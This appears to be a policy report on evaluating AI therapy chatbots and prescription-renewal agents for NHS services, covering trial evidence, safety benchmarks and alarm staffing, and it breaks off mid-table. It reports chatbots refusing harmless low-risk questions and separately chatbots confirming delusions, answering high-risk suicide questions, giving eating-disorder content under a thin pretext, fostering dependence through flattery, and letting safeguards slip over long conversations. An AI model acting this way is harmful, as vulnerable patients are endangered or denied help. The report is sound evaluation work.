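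The effect size for anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, and for weight concerns it was 0.82 and then 0.63, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a critical review of the trial. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on only part of the sample. For example, the eight-week effect on weight concerns could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07, which is negligible, to 1.18, which is very large.

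Publicity about the trial uses a more flattering measure, which doesn't subtract the improvement in the untreated waitlist group. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions among Therabot users of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in eating-related concerns. At four weeks, depression had improved 43% as much in the waitlist group as in the Therabot group.

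Staff also reviewed every reply after Therabot had sent it, which must have meant reading about 25,000 replies. They stepped in 15 times over safety, for example when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 users would need more than 2,600 interventions. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a team of trained reviewers, and a health service that bought only the software would be buying something the trial did not test. Dartmouth itself warns that generative systems without clinical oversight can endanger people in a crisis.

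The trial's strengths include that only seven people were lost over eight weeks and that the researchers tried to contact both groups equally often. However, participants knew which group they were in and scored their own symptoms. About 27% were already receiving other treatment, and 17 people were receiving both medication and psychotherapy. Roughly 60% had a university degree. The team that built Therabot also ran the trial, and Jacobson and Michael Heinz, the paper's first author, have since co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it into use. Further trials in clinical settings are finishing or about to start.

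The trial is good evidence that Therabot, under close supervision, is better than a month or two of waiting, at least for people who would answer an advertisement for an AI study. It doesn't show whether Therabot is better than other treatments a health service could offer.

### Why a waitlist makes treatments look better

People who get the treatment in a waitlist-controlled trial also get attention, a daily reminder to look after themselves and a reason to expect improvement. These can lift their scores, apart from any effect of the therapy itself. Some people on the waitlist are disappointed to miss out for now, and some put off other steps, such as seeing a doctor or exercising more, because they expect treatment later. These reactions further widen the gap between the groups.

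A waitlist accounts for patients who would have recovered anyway, and it is still a fair comparison if the service has nothing else to offer. But English services can usually offer something. Around Bristol, for example, patients wait less for SilverCloud than for CBT with a therapist. The alternative to a chatbot there would be SilverCloud, or a workbook that a patient could have the same day. An informative trial for that service would use an active comparator, meaning the other group also gets a real treatment or something that resembles one.

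### Limbic Care against a workbook

McFadyen and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 540 American adults who had raised anxiety or depression scores, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For six weeks, 322 had Limbic Care and 218 had a digital workbook. Limbic's therapists wrote the workbook from the same CBT material, so the main difference was whether people worked through an exercise in conversation with AI or read it on a page. Participants earned money for completing weekly questionnaires but not for using either product.

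People in the app group opened the app 2.4 times as often as the other group opened the workbook, and spent 61 minutes on it over the six weeks, compared with 16 minutes for the workbook. This comparison slightly favours the app, because one in ten people in the workbook group printed a copy and the researchers could not track how long they spent on paper.

The extra use brought no extra improvement in symptoms. Depression scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook, and anxiety scores by 2.46 and 3.13. The study's confidence intervals make it unlikely that either group was more than about one point ahead of the other by the end of the six weeks.

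The app and the workbook may have worked equally well. The paper favours this explanation because both groups improved by more than waitlist groups usually do. But Therabot's waitlist group improved by 2.63 points on the same depression scale in four weeks, about as much as Limbic Care's users did in six. The comparison is rough, since people in the Therabot trial probably started with worse depression and had more room to improve. Even so, neither the app nor the workbook may have helped much, and the trial cannot show which explanation is right because it had no untreated group.

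The paper also reports that people who completed more of the app's guided sessions, in which the AI explores a problem and then picks an exercise, had larger improvements in anxiety and daily functioning. Because they chose to do those sessions, their improvement may reflect a stronger determination to get better. The researchers rightly treat this as an idea to test in another trial, and marketing material should not present it as a finding.

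Limbic employees and the company's chief executive, Ross Harper, helped write the paper. The researchers planned a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show that a treatment is not worse than an accepted one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They instead analysed the results as a test of whether the app was better. They also replaced one main outcome, completing the therapy, with time spent on the materials, because they could not tell which workbook pages people had read. They disclose both changes. The company's researchers also deserve credit for publishing a result that does little for its sales.

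### Extra recoveries per 100 patients

An effect size means little to someone planning a service, but it is easy to convert into a number of patients who recover. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 people on a waitlist recover during a trial, meaning their score drops below the level that counts as a clinical problem. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person on the waitlist is 0.84 standard deviations short of recovery. A chatbot with an effect size of 0.58, roughly Therabot's four-week figure for depression, narrows that gap to 0.26, and about 40 in 100 people then recover.

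In general, the recovery rate with treatment is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*r*) + *d*), where *r* is the comparison group's recovery rate, *d* is the effect size, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the proportion of people below it. This can be calculated with a single spreadsheet formula.

If the comparison group instead used a workbook with an effect size of 0.4 over the waitlist, 33 in 100 people would recover. The chatbot would still help 40 in 100 recover, but choosing it over the workbook would gain the service only seven more recoveries per 100 people.

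| What patients would otherwise get | Recover without the chatbot | Recover with it | Extra recoveries per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (waitlist) | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| A moderately good workbook | 33 | 40 | 7 |
| A workbook as good as the chatbot | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the chatbot cost £60 a patient and the workbook were free, each extra recovery would cost about £300 in the first case and £900 in the second. In the third case, which is closest to the Limbic Care result, the spending would increase use but produce no extra recoveries. Suppliers have a strong incentive to quote the first case, so a commissioner should work out which case describes the local service before discussing price.

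### Limbic's studies in the NHS

Limbic's best-known results come from NHS patients, which is an advantage over volunteers from a research website. But the results are observational. Researchers compared people who used a tool with people who didn't, without randomly assigning them to either group.

*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) studies Limbic Care as a support between sessions of group CBT. Its authors' affiliations include Limbic and Everyturn, the provider whose services took part. Limbic's *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* describes 150 patients who used the app and 94 who did not. According to Medical Device Network, users attended 42% more sessions than non-users, had a 25% higher recovery rate and were 23% less likely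 to drop out.

The news report does not specify whether these percentages are relative increases or percentage points. If 40% of patients recovered without the app, a 25% relative increase would bring recovery to 50%, while an increase of 25 percentage points would bring it to 65%. The larger problem is that people who install an app and do the homework are probably also people who attend sessions. Attendance can also affect app use, because a patient who leaves after two sessions has had less time to start using the app.

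A comparison with the randomised trial suggests that it matters which patients choose to use the app. McFadyen and colleagues decided how many people they needed by looking at NHS records for 147 patients who had logged in to Limbic Care and 93 who never had, a group almost the same size as the one in the NHS study. The records suggested that the app improved anxiety scores by an extra 0.8 points. The researchers then ran a trial big enough to detect that difference, and the app showed no advantage. The NHS patients were also seeing therapists, who directed them to suitable material each week, so the app may do more in that setting. Nobody can tell from the existing studies how much of the NHS result came from the app and how much from the people who chose it.

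*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage et al., 2023) evaluated the referral chatbot Limbic Access in several Talking Therapies services after a pilot with 7,176 patients. The paper discloses that some of its authors developed and sell the product. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* reports that patients in the study who used the tool waited less time for assessment and treatment, dropped out less and recovered more often than those who came through the usual route.

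The referral chatbot plausibly shortens waits, since it gathers symptom scores before the first appointment and saves staff time. The claim that it improves recovery is much weaker. Patients who complete a chatbot referral may be less ill or more comfortable with technology than those who telephone, and either difference could explain why more of them recover.

A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, also led by Johanna Habicht, examined access directly. It linked the referral chatbot to more referrals from Asian and Black patients, and from non-binary people where the form let them describe themselves that way. In *Unequal benefits, unequal harms*, a July 2026 discussion paper from the Centre for Mental Health, Gilbert calls the study promising but preliminary. If the finding holds up, it is a real benefit, because those patients might otherwise not have come forward. But the benefit is in access,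 and more referrals to the same number of therapists will lengthen the queue, so commissioners who pay for a referral tool should also budget for the people it brings in.

### What the pooled trials show

Meta-analyses combine the results of many trials. Recent ones mostly find that chatbots reduce depression somewhat over a few weeks, and they disagree about anxiety. (Positive effect sizes here favour the chatbot.)

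*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants and found an effect of 0.40. For anxiety, it pooled eight studies with 1,161 participants and found practically no effect (0.03). *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a separate analysis of 18 trials, which found a smaller benefit for depression (0.26) but a small benefit for anxiety (0.19). *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies of CBT chatbots and found consistent short-term gains for depression but mixed results for anxiety. The weaker evidence for anxiety matters particularly to Talking Therapies services, because they treat both conditions.

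Results also vary widely between trials. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combined 11 randomised trials with 2,220 participants and found an effect of 0.46 on depression, but the confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 1.02, which includes no effect. The review's P value of 0.01 would normally indicate a clear result, but it does not fit that interval, which is the safer guide. The review also estimated that the true effect in another similar setting could be anywhere from −0.58 to 1.50, so a health service cannot assume that the chatbot it chooses will achieve the average effect.

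Results vary partly because the comparison groups differ. In the 18-trial analysis, five trials used a waitlist, two used no treatment, four used books, and the others used comparisons ranging from information leaflets to virtual reality therapy. A commissioner cannot tell from an average across these how a chatbot compares with any one of them.

Much of the evidence is also about older software. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found an overall effect of 0.43 on depression among adolescents and young adults. The most reliable results came from chatbots that retrieve prewritten replies, followed by those that follow fixed rules. The effect of generative chatbots may be large, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, also noted that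 most earlier reviews had examined rule-based or retrieval-based systems. Gilbert reports that Woebot, one of the most studied chatbots, is no longer on sale to the public. If a supplier of a generative product cites a meta-analysis, the commissioner should ask how many of the pooled trials tested generative products, and whether any tested the supplier's own product.

### Comparisons with other chatbots and with therapists

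A specialised product may be no better than ChatGPT. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative chatbot built on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. According to Gilbert, depressive symptoms fell significantly in both chatbot groups compared with the questionnaire-only group, but many people dropped out of the group with the specialised product. The trial was a pilot, too small to rank the two chatbots, but it gives buyers a reasonable basis for asking a supplier to prove that its product is more effective than a general chatbot, or at least safer.

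Evaluators also need to check whether generative AI improves on simpler software. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial in which 160 American adults used either Woebot with some generative features or the same product with fixed rules. Neither participants nor researchers knew which version each person had. This design shows that researchers can blind an app trial when it compares two versions, although suppliers sometimes argue that blinding is impossible. The study lasted only two weeks, with no follow-up, and focused on safety and user experience, so it cannot show which version treats depression better.

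None of the trials described here randomly assigned patients to a generative chatbot or a human therapist. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* (2025) describes a study in which 75 mental health professionals and trainees read two written CBT sessions, one by a human and one by a chatbot, and rated the human's higher. The study measured professionals' opinions of two transcripts rather than patients' outcomes, and a different pair of transcripts might have been rated differently.

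The claim that chatbots work as well as therapists is also poorly supported. The 18-trial analysis concluded that chatbots reduced depression over four to eight weeks about as much as face-to-face therapy does, but none of its listed comparison groups received face-to-face therapy, except perhaps some people in usual treatment. The conclusion must have relied on figures from other studies, with different patients and different comparators. Therabot users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist, but that rating does not measure recovery. Heinz and colleagues themselves call for an active control and for comparisons with an equal amount of in-person therapy.

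### Patients the trials leave out

The Limbic Care trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, used recreational drugs more than weekly, had recently changed psychiatric medication or were already in therapy. It also excluded anyone who drank ten or more units of alcohol a week, although British guidelines treat up to 14 as low-risk. Participants needed a smartphone and fluent English. About 70% were white, about 70% were female, and the average age was around 37.

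These are sensible precautions in an early trial, but they make a good safety record easier to achieve. The researchers found no serious adverse events, and 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported a new health problem. An NHS service cannot assume the app would be as safe for its own patients, many of whom drink, take new antidepressants or have thought about suicide. The trial also provides no evidence about the Bristol patients who need an interpreter, because they could not have joined it.

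According to Gilbert, evidence is scarcest for people in deprived areas, ethnic minorities, disabled and neurodivergent people, and those with severe mental illness or a history of trauma. Gilbert writes as a patient advocate who has used ChatGPT during mental illness, and the paper is a discussion of the literature rather than a systematic review, but the trials described above have the same gaps. Gilbert also warns that older and poorer people may benefit less because they have less internet access, less confidence with technology or no private place to talk.

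The paper cites a survey of people with psychosis in which 90% owned a smartphone and 88% would try a mental health app, so reluctance alone doesn't explain the difficulty with severe mental illness. Chatbots may also be more dangerous for these patients, because software that tends to agree with its user can reinforce a delusion. A trial in adults with mild anxiety therefore doesn't show how much a chatbot would help or harm this group.

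*The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that the Therabot participants in the eating disorder category were at high risk but did not have an established disorder. The result may support an attempt at prevention, but it does not support treating someone who has anorexia.

Trials rarely include enough people to measure a product's effect on each group separately. A commissioner can at least require the supplier to publish how many people from each group took part, how many stopped using the product and how they fared, and can collect the same figures locally. If nobody from a group took part, giving the product to that group is in effect a trial, and should have the consent and monitoring that a trial requires.

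### The minimum evidence for each use

Support between therapy sessions needs the least evidence, because a therapist still sees the patient and can notice if the app isn't helping. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz described a chatbot guiding patients through exercises they would otherwise do alone. The minimum is one randomised trial that gives patients already in therapy either the app or the usual homework, and measures recovery at the end of treatment and a few months later. Limbic has an observational study in this setting and a randomised trial outside it, so it could run the missing trial fairly quickly. An NHS service could help by randomly choosing which therapy groups get the app first.

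A product that replaces waiting should be tested with people on a waiting list. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, studied a rule-based chatbot for people awaiting treatment for eating disorders, which shows that this is possible even with a group that many trials avoid. The comparison group should get the best alternative the service could offer immediately, probably a workbook or an established digital programme with some human support. The trial should last as long as the local wait, which may be many months, and record how many people leave the queue and why. Otherwise, someone who gives up on therapy because a chatbot disappointed them would look like a success in the waiting-time figures. Until such a trial exists, patients who accept a chatbot should keep their place in the queue.

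Replacing a therapist with an AI agent requires a non-inferiority trial against therapy from a qualified human, with far more patients than any trial described here. To rule out a shortfall of more than 0.2 standard deviations, or a little over one point on the PHQ-9, researchers would need about 1,050 patients even if the two treatments were equally good, and more to allow for dropout. Therabot's trial had 210. Assessors who do not know which treatment a patient had should measure recovery, and follow-up should last at least a year because relapse is common. An independent team should test the version for sale, with the level of staff monitoring the service intends to pay for. A second team should repeat the trial before any authority closes a therapist's post based on the result.

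## Testing for missed crises and harmful replies

A trial of 1,050 patients could show that a chatbot treats depression as well as a therapist does without showing how often it fails someone in danger. If none of a product's *n* users comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is because the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5% only when the rate *p* reaches roughly 3/*n*.

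The Limbic Care trial, which screened out people at risk of self-harm, recorded no serious events among its 322 app users. That result is compatible with a rate of up to 93 serious events per 10,000 users. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 users without a serious event.

### How testers look for rare failures

Testers create dangerous situations or search for them in records. The simplest method is a scripted case, a fixed message that they send to every product. Scripts cost little to run and make products easy to compare, but a single message cannot reveal problems that develop gradually over a conversation, and a developer can train a model to pass a published script. To find these gradual problems, testers use simulated patients, in which a second AI model plays a patient with a set history and responds to whatever the chatbot writes.

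Clinicians can judge the replies by rating transcripts against a written standard, but this is slow, so researchers often have them rate a sample and use it to check an AI judge that rates the rest. Clinicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because clinicians disagree with each other. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinicians who read the same transcript chose the same level of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time.

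Reviewing real conversations shows how patients write, but it can begin only once people are using the product. A careful authority would use all of these methods, because each can miss failures that another would catch.

| Failure | How it shows | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed suicidal intent | The chatbot answers a practical question and ignores the hint behind it | Send direct and indirect hints at several levels of risk |
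| Agreement with delusions | It treats a false belief as true and builds on it | Simulate a patient who wants the belief confirmed |
| Encouragement of disordered eating | It helps with extreme dieting or with hiding it | Ask for such help, with and without an innocent excuse |
| Growing dependence | It takes the place of friends or staff, and the patient uses it more and more | Simulate a patient who wants no other support, and track use over weeks |
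| Stigma | It treats people with a diagnosis as dangerous or unreliable | Ask the same questions about people with and without a diagnosis |
| Weakening safeguards | It handles a warning sign well early on but badly after many messages | Give the same signs early, late and spread out |

Dependence is especially hard to detect before launch. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. People who used a deliberately flattering assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Patients may well like such an assistant, so satisfaction scores won't reveal dependence.

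*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) covers two ways a chatbot's safeguards can weaken. In one, a patient keeps asking for comfort while slowly getting worse. In the other, a patient demands more as soon as the chatbot relaxes a limit. The first is easier to miss because no single message looks alarming.

### What the 2025 studies found

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested the large language models (LLMs) behind generative chatbots. They described fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles, and asked the models questions such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 75% of the time, but neither showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles. The researchers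 acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a chatbot treats a patient. None of the 2026 studies described below repeats these questions, so it is unclear how newer models would answer.

The researchers also wrote ten messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one, the user claims to be dead. An appropriate reply would tell the user that they are alive, but none of the models did. Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, sympathised with the user's feelings "after passing away".

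The models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time overall, and GPT-4o did so only about 45% of the time on delusions. Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. Commercial therapy chatbots replied appropriately only about half the time, although the researchers could send each one just ten messages.

According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025), a team at RAND, an American research institute, put 30 questions about suicide, at five levels of risk, to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Ryan McBain, who led the study, said in Harvard University's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) that the chatbots uniformly declined to answer the very high-risk questions.

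The chatbots were too open with some dangerous questions at the next risk level down and too cautious with some useful ones. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*, ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions, while the chatbots hesitated over questions from people seeking therapeutic help.

### What changed with newer models

Newer models rarely fail the crudest tests. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested models on two older sets of plainly unsafe requests, and every model passed almost every time. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, whose app Ash was one of the systems tested.

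When they reran the RAND questions, GPT-5.2 almost never answered the very high-risk ones directly but still answered 56% of the high-risk ones. Ash's model answered none of the high-risk questions, but it also avoided about 95% of the very low-risk ones, where a direct answer would probably do no harm. A product that refuses to discuss suicide at all can pass a safety test, but it would be a poor therapist.

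Newer models were not always safer either. On prompts about eating disorders, GPT-5 produced potentially harmful content 18% of the time, GPT-5.2 54% and Ash's model 8.4%. The rate for Ash's model rose to 18% when the tester added that the request was for a presentation. An authority should therefore repeat its tests whenever a supplier changes the model, even if the supplier calls the change an upgrade.

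The most informative test for delusions and mania is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran each combination three times on each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

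Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and their behaviour worsened as conversations went on. Warm replies were often part of the problem, because encouragement that helps a sad person can make a manic person more overconfident. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and GPT-5 averaged 3.02, while Grok 4 had the worst score. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The simulated users were deliberately trying to provoke failures, so these scores do not measure how often ordinary patients would encounter them.

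In K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues tested 33 newer models in 125 configurations, using 200 simulated patients whose conversations involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk at all. The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk, where the worst configuration scored 22.1. Weaker models could sound supportive without asking the questions needed to judge how much danger someone is in.

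Instructions to behave like a therapist lowered the combined risk score in 37 of 61 comparisons but raised it in the other 24. A good score for a model is therefore weak evidence that a product running the same model with different instructions would also score well.

### Hints spread through a conversation

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score on K-Bench, but it did very badly in the study by Peart and colleagues. They tested six models in June and July 2026 with a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend. During the conversation, the user gave five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as sleeping badly and avoiding people. In one version all five hints came in the last message, and in the other they were spread through the conversation. Three community mental health workers helped write the cases, and two of them set the minimum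 acceptable response for each.

| Model | Met the standard with hints together | Met it with hints spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The two studies probably disagree because they put the model in different situations. K-Bench's patients talk about their mental health, which is closer to a therapy session. In the other study, the user wants help with dinner and mentions bad sleep in passing. Scattered hints like this are closer to how someone on a waiting list would use a general chatbot, although a therapy patient can also hide a serious problem among small ones.

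Peart and colleagues warn that a model trained to detect scattered hints might interrupt ordinary conversations, so tests also need harmless cases. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes simulated patients built from 583 written accounts. Some are safe cases, which show when a model escalates unnecessarily.

An authority should also ask who rated the conversations used to validate a benchmark. *VERA-MH* (2026) covers only suicidal thoughts, so that its clinical standards can be more specific. The six clinicians who rated 90 conversations to validate it all worked for Spring Health, an American mental health company, according to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). Their ratings may still be sound, but a public buyer would do better to recruit its own raters and keep its test cases private.

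K-Bench and the study of scattered hints both tested models without the extra safety software that a finished product may have. Neither tested Limbic Care or Therabot. An authority can use these results to choose what to test, but it still has to test the actual product.

### When people use the chatbot themselves

Testing with simulated patients may also make a chatbot look more useful than it is. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to name possible causes and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*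 (2026) calls it the largest user study of its kind.

When tested alone with the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

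In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Participants also failed to act on some of the chatbots' correct suggestions. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the chatbot replies advised one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Current models may ask better questions, so the 34.5% figure is not a reliable estimate for products on sale now. The study also covered physical illness rather than therapy.

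Its warning about testing methods is more durable. When AI models played the participants, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their success in each scenario was unrelated to that of real people. K-Bench checked that its simulated patients wrote like real users, but only in conversations without risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations did not let people at risk continue. It remains largely unknown how closely simulated patients resemble real ones in a crisis, so a product that passes simulated tests should go on to supervised tests with people.

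### Reviewing real conversations

The audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues is the largest review of real conversations described here. It covered 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge checked each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's separate safety software had not.

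The safety software missed 80 confirmed cases. In 77 of these, the chatbot itself provided a second layer of protection by giving the user details of a crisis service. The software caught 456 of the flagged conversations, so even if all of those were genuine, it found at most 85% of the cases.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the software judge had flagged. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and the judge had flagged all six. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detected, was therefore 100%, but with only six cases the true figure could be as low as 54%. Its specificity, the share of harmless conversations it did not flag, was 99.2%.

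The audit counts a case as a success if the user received details of a crisis service. It does not show whether users called the service or what happened to them afterwards. A health service has a duty to its patients that may extend well beyond displaying a phone number, so it needs to decide who will respond to an alarm.

### Missed cases and false alarms per 10,000 users

Suppose 10,000 patients use a therapy chatbot and 1% of them are in suicidal crisis in a given week. Safety software with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99.2% would catch 85 of the 100 people in crisis and miss 15. It would also raise false alarms for 0.8% of the other 9,900, or about 79 people.

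With *N* users, a crisis rate *r*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the software misses *N* × *r* × (1 − *s*) people in crisis and raises *N* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*) false alarms. The table assumes that each alarm takes half an hour to handle, including reading the conversation, contacting the patient and writing a note.

| Assumptions | Missed | False alarms | All alarms | Staff hours a week |
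|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 | 79 | 164 | 82 |
| Specificity of 95% | 15 | 495 | 580 | 290 |
| Sensitivity of 54% | 46 | 79 | 133 | 67 |
| Crisis rate of 0.15% | 2 | 80 | 93 | 46 |

The last row uses OpenAI's estimate, cited by Peart and colleagues, of the share of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The rate would probably be higher among patients of a mental health service. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about six in seven alarms are false because real cases are so rare, even though the software is no less accurate.

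If each member of staff can spend 30 hours a week on alarms, the first case needs about three people to handle them. But patients use these apps at night, and keeping one person on duty at all hours takes six people, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. With a specificity of 95%, the service would need about ten people. A supplier's price per patient may not cover any of these staff.

Staff shortages can also make the software less sensitive. In September, clinicians reviewed the Ash conversations that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings. By December, the team required a flag in at least three readings, because there were more false alarms than the reviewers could keep up with. The change may have caused few missed failures, since none of the 318 September conversations flagged only once or twice was a failure. Even so, a health service should decide for itself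 how many missed cases it will accept, rather than let a supplier decide by adjusting a threshold.

### Human services miss crises too

The best argument for accepting some missed cases is that clinicians also miss some. The *Annual Report 2026* of Britain's national inquiry into suicide by mental health patients (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of people who died by suicide between 2013 and 2023 had been in contact with mental health services in the previous year. Among patients whose main diagnosis was an anxiety disorder, clinicians had judged the short-term risk to be low or absent in 83% of cases. Only a quarter of these patients were receiving psychological therapy, so for many of them a chatbot would not have replaced a therapist.

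These figures don't show that software would do better. They count only people who died, so they leave out everyone a clinician recognised as being in danger and helped. Suicide is also rare enough that "low risk" can be a reasonable judgement about a patient who later dies. A clinician who underestimates the danger may still arrange another appointment, speak to the family or change the treatment.

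In a poll for the charity Mental Health UK, cited by Peart and colleagues, one in five people who had used chatbots for their mental health said this had helped them avoid a potential crisis. Of these users, 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. The poll cannot show what would have happened to them without the chatbot.

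As with prescription renewals, the answer depends on how many users would otherwise have had no help. The comparison with clinicians would be easier to test. Clinicians could read the same conversations as the software without seeing its results, and an independent panel could count what each missed.

A trial would have to be very large to show whether access to a chatbot prevents more harm than it causes. Researchers would randomly offer the chatbot to some people on a waiting list and follow everyone through hospital and death records, including those who stopped using it. If 1% of the waiting group needed hospital treatment for self-harm over six months, detecting a fall to 0.75% would take about 22,000 people in each group. No supplier has run a trial close to that size, but NHS Talking Therapies received more than 158,000 new referrals in June 2026.

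## Testing whether medication decisions are safe

Renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, even though the patient usually gets the same tablets as before. Since the last prescription, the patient may have become pregnant, started another medicine or developed kidney disease. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made this point in its letter against the Doctronic pilot, arguing that at each refill a clinician has to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and contraindications (conditions that make a drug unsafe), and check whether the drug still works. The board warned that patients who keep refilling without this reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

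Clinicians do not always meet that standard, and a busy practice may approve a repeat prescription in seconds. An agent that asked every question every time could be more thorough, but whether it would be safer depends on how many answers it can get.

### What a renewal check needs to know

Three common drugs show how much the check varies.

| Drug | What the patient can report | What needs a test or a record |
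|---|---|---|
| Sertraline, an antidepressant | Mood, suicidal thoughts, side effects, pregnancy | Past episodes of mania, other prescriptions, sodium level in some older patients |
| Lithium, for bipolar disorder | Tremor, vomiting, new painkillers, pregnancy | Lithium level, kidney and thyroid function, calcium |
| Warfarin, a blood thinner | Bleeding, missed doses, alcohol, new antibiotics, pregnancy | INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots |

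An agent can do most of the sertraline check by asking questions. Doctronic's list already includes drugs for depression, according to Stanford Law School. But a patient who wants the tablets today has a reason to hide suicidal thoughts, because reporting them would send the case to a doctor and delay the supply. Antidepressants can also trigger mania in someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder, and a person who is becoming manic may report feeling better than ever.

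To decide whether lithium is safe for a patient, an agent needs the latest test results and their dates, not just the patient's word that the tests took place. An effective dose of lithium is close to a toxic one, and the level in the blood can rise when a patient is dehydrated, takes ibuprofen or starts certain blood pressure tablets. Kidney function can also decline for months before the patient notices anything.

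The risk from warfarin can change between prescription renewals. The usual target is an INR between 2 and 3, and some antibiotics can push it much higher within days. In a sample of 200,000 adults in north-west England, 337 had taken warfarin and an antibiotic together for at least two weeks at some point since 2020, but these patients were taking both for only 1.2% of the period. A check every 90 days, by software or a doctor, would miss most of those weeks. Safe use of warfarin depends on regular INR tests and on someone acting on the results between renewals.

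Doctronic checks each renewal for drug interactions using First Data Bank, a commercial drug database, according to its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*. This is a sensible safeguard for the medicines on the patient's list, but it cannot catch interactions with unlisted ones, such as ibuprofen that a patient on lithium bought at a supermarket and forgot to mention.

### Grading the task as well as the drug

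Permission to "prescribe" can cover tasks with very different risks. An authority should grade each one separately, roughly in this order:

| Task | What the agent has to get right | Risk |
|---|---|---|
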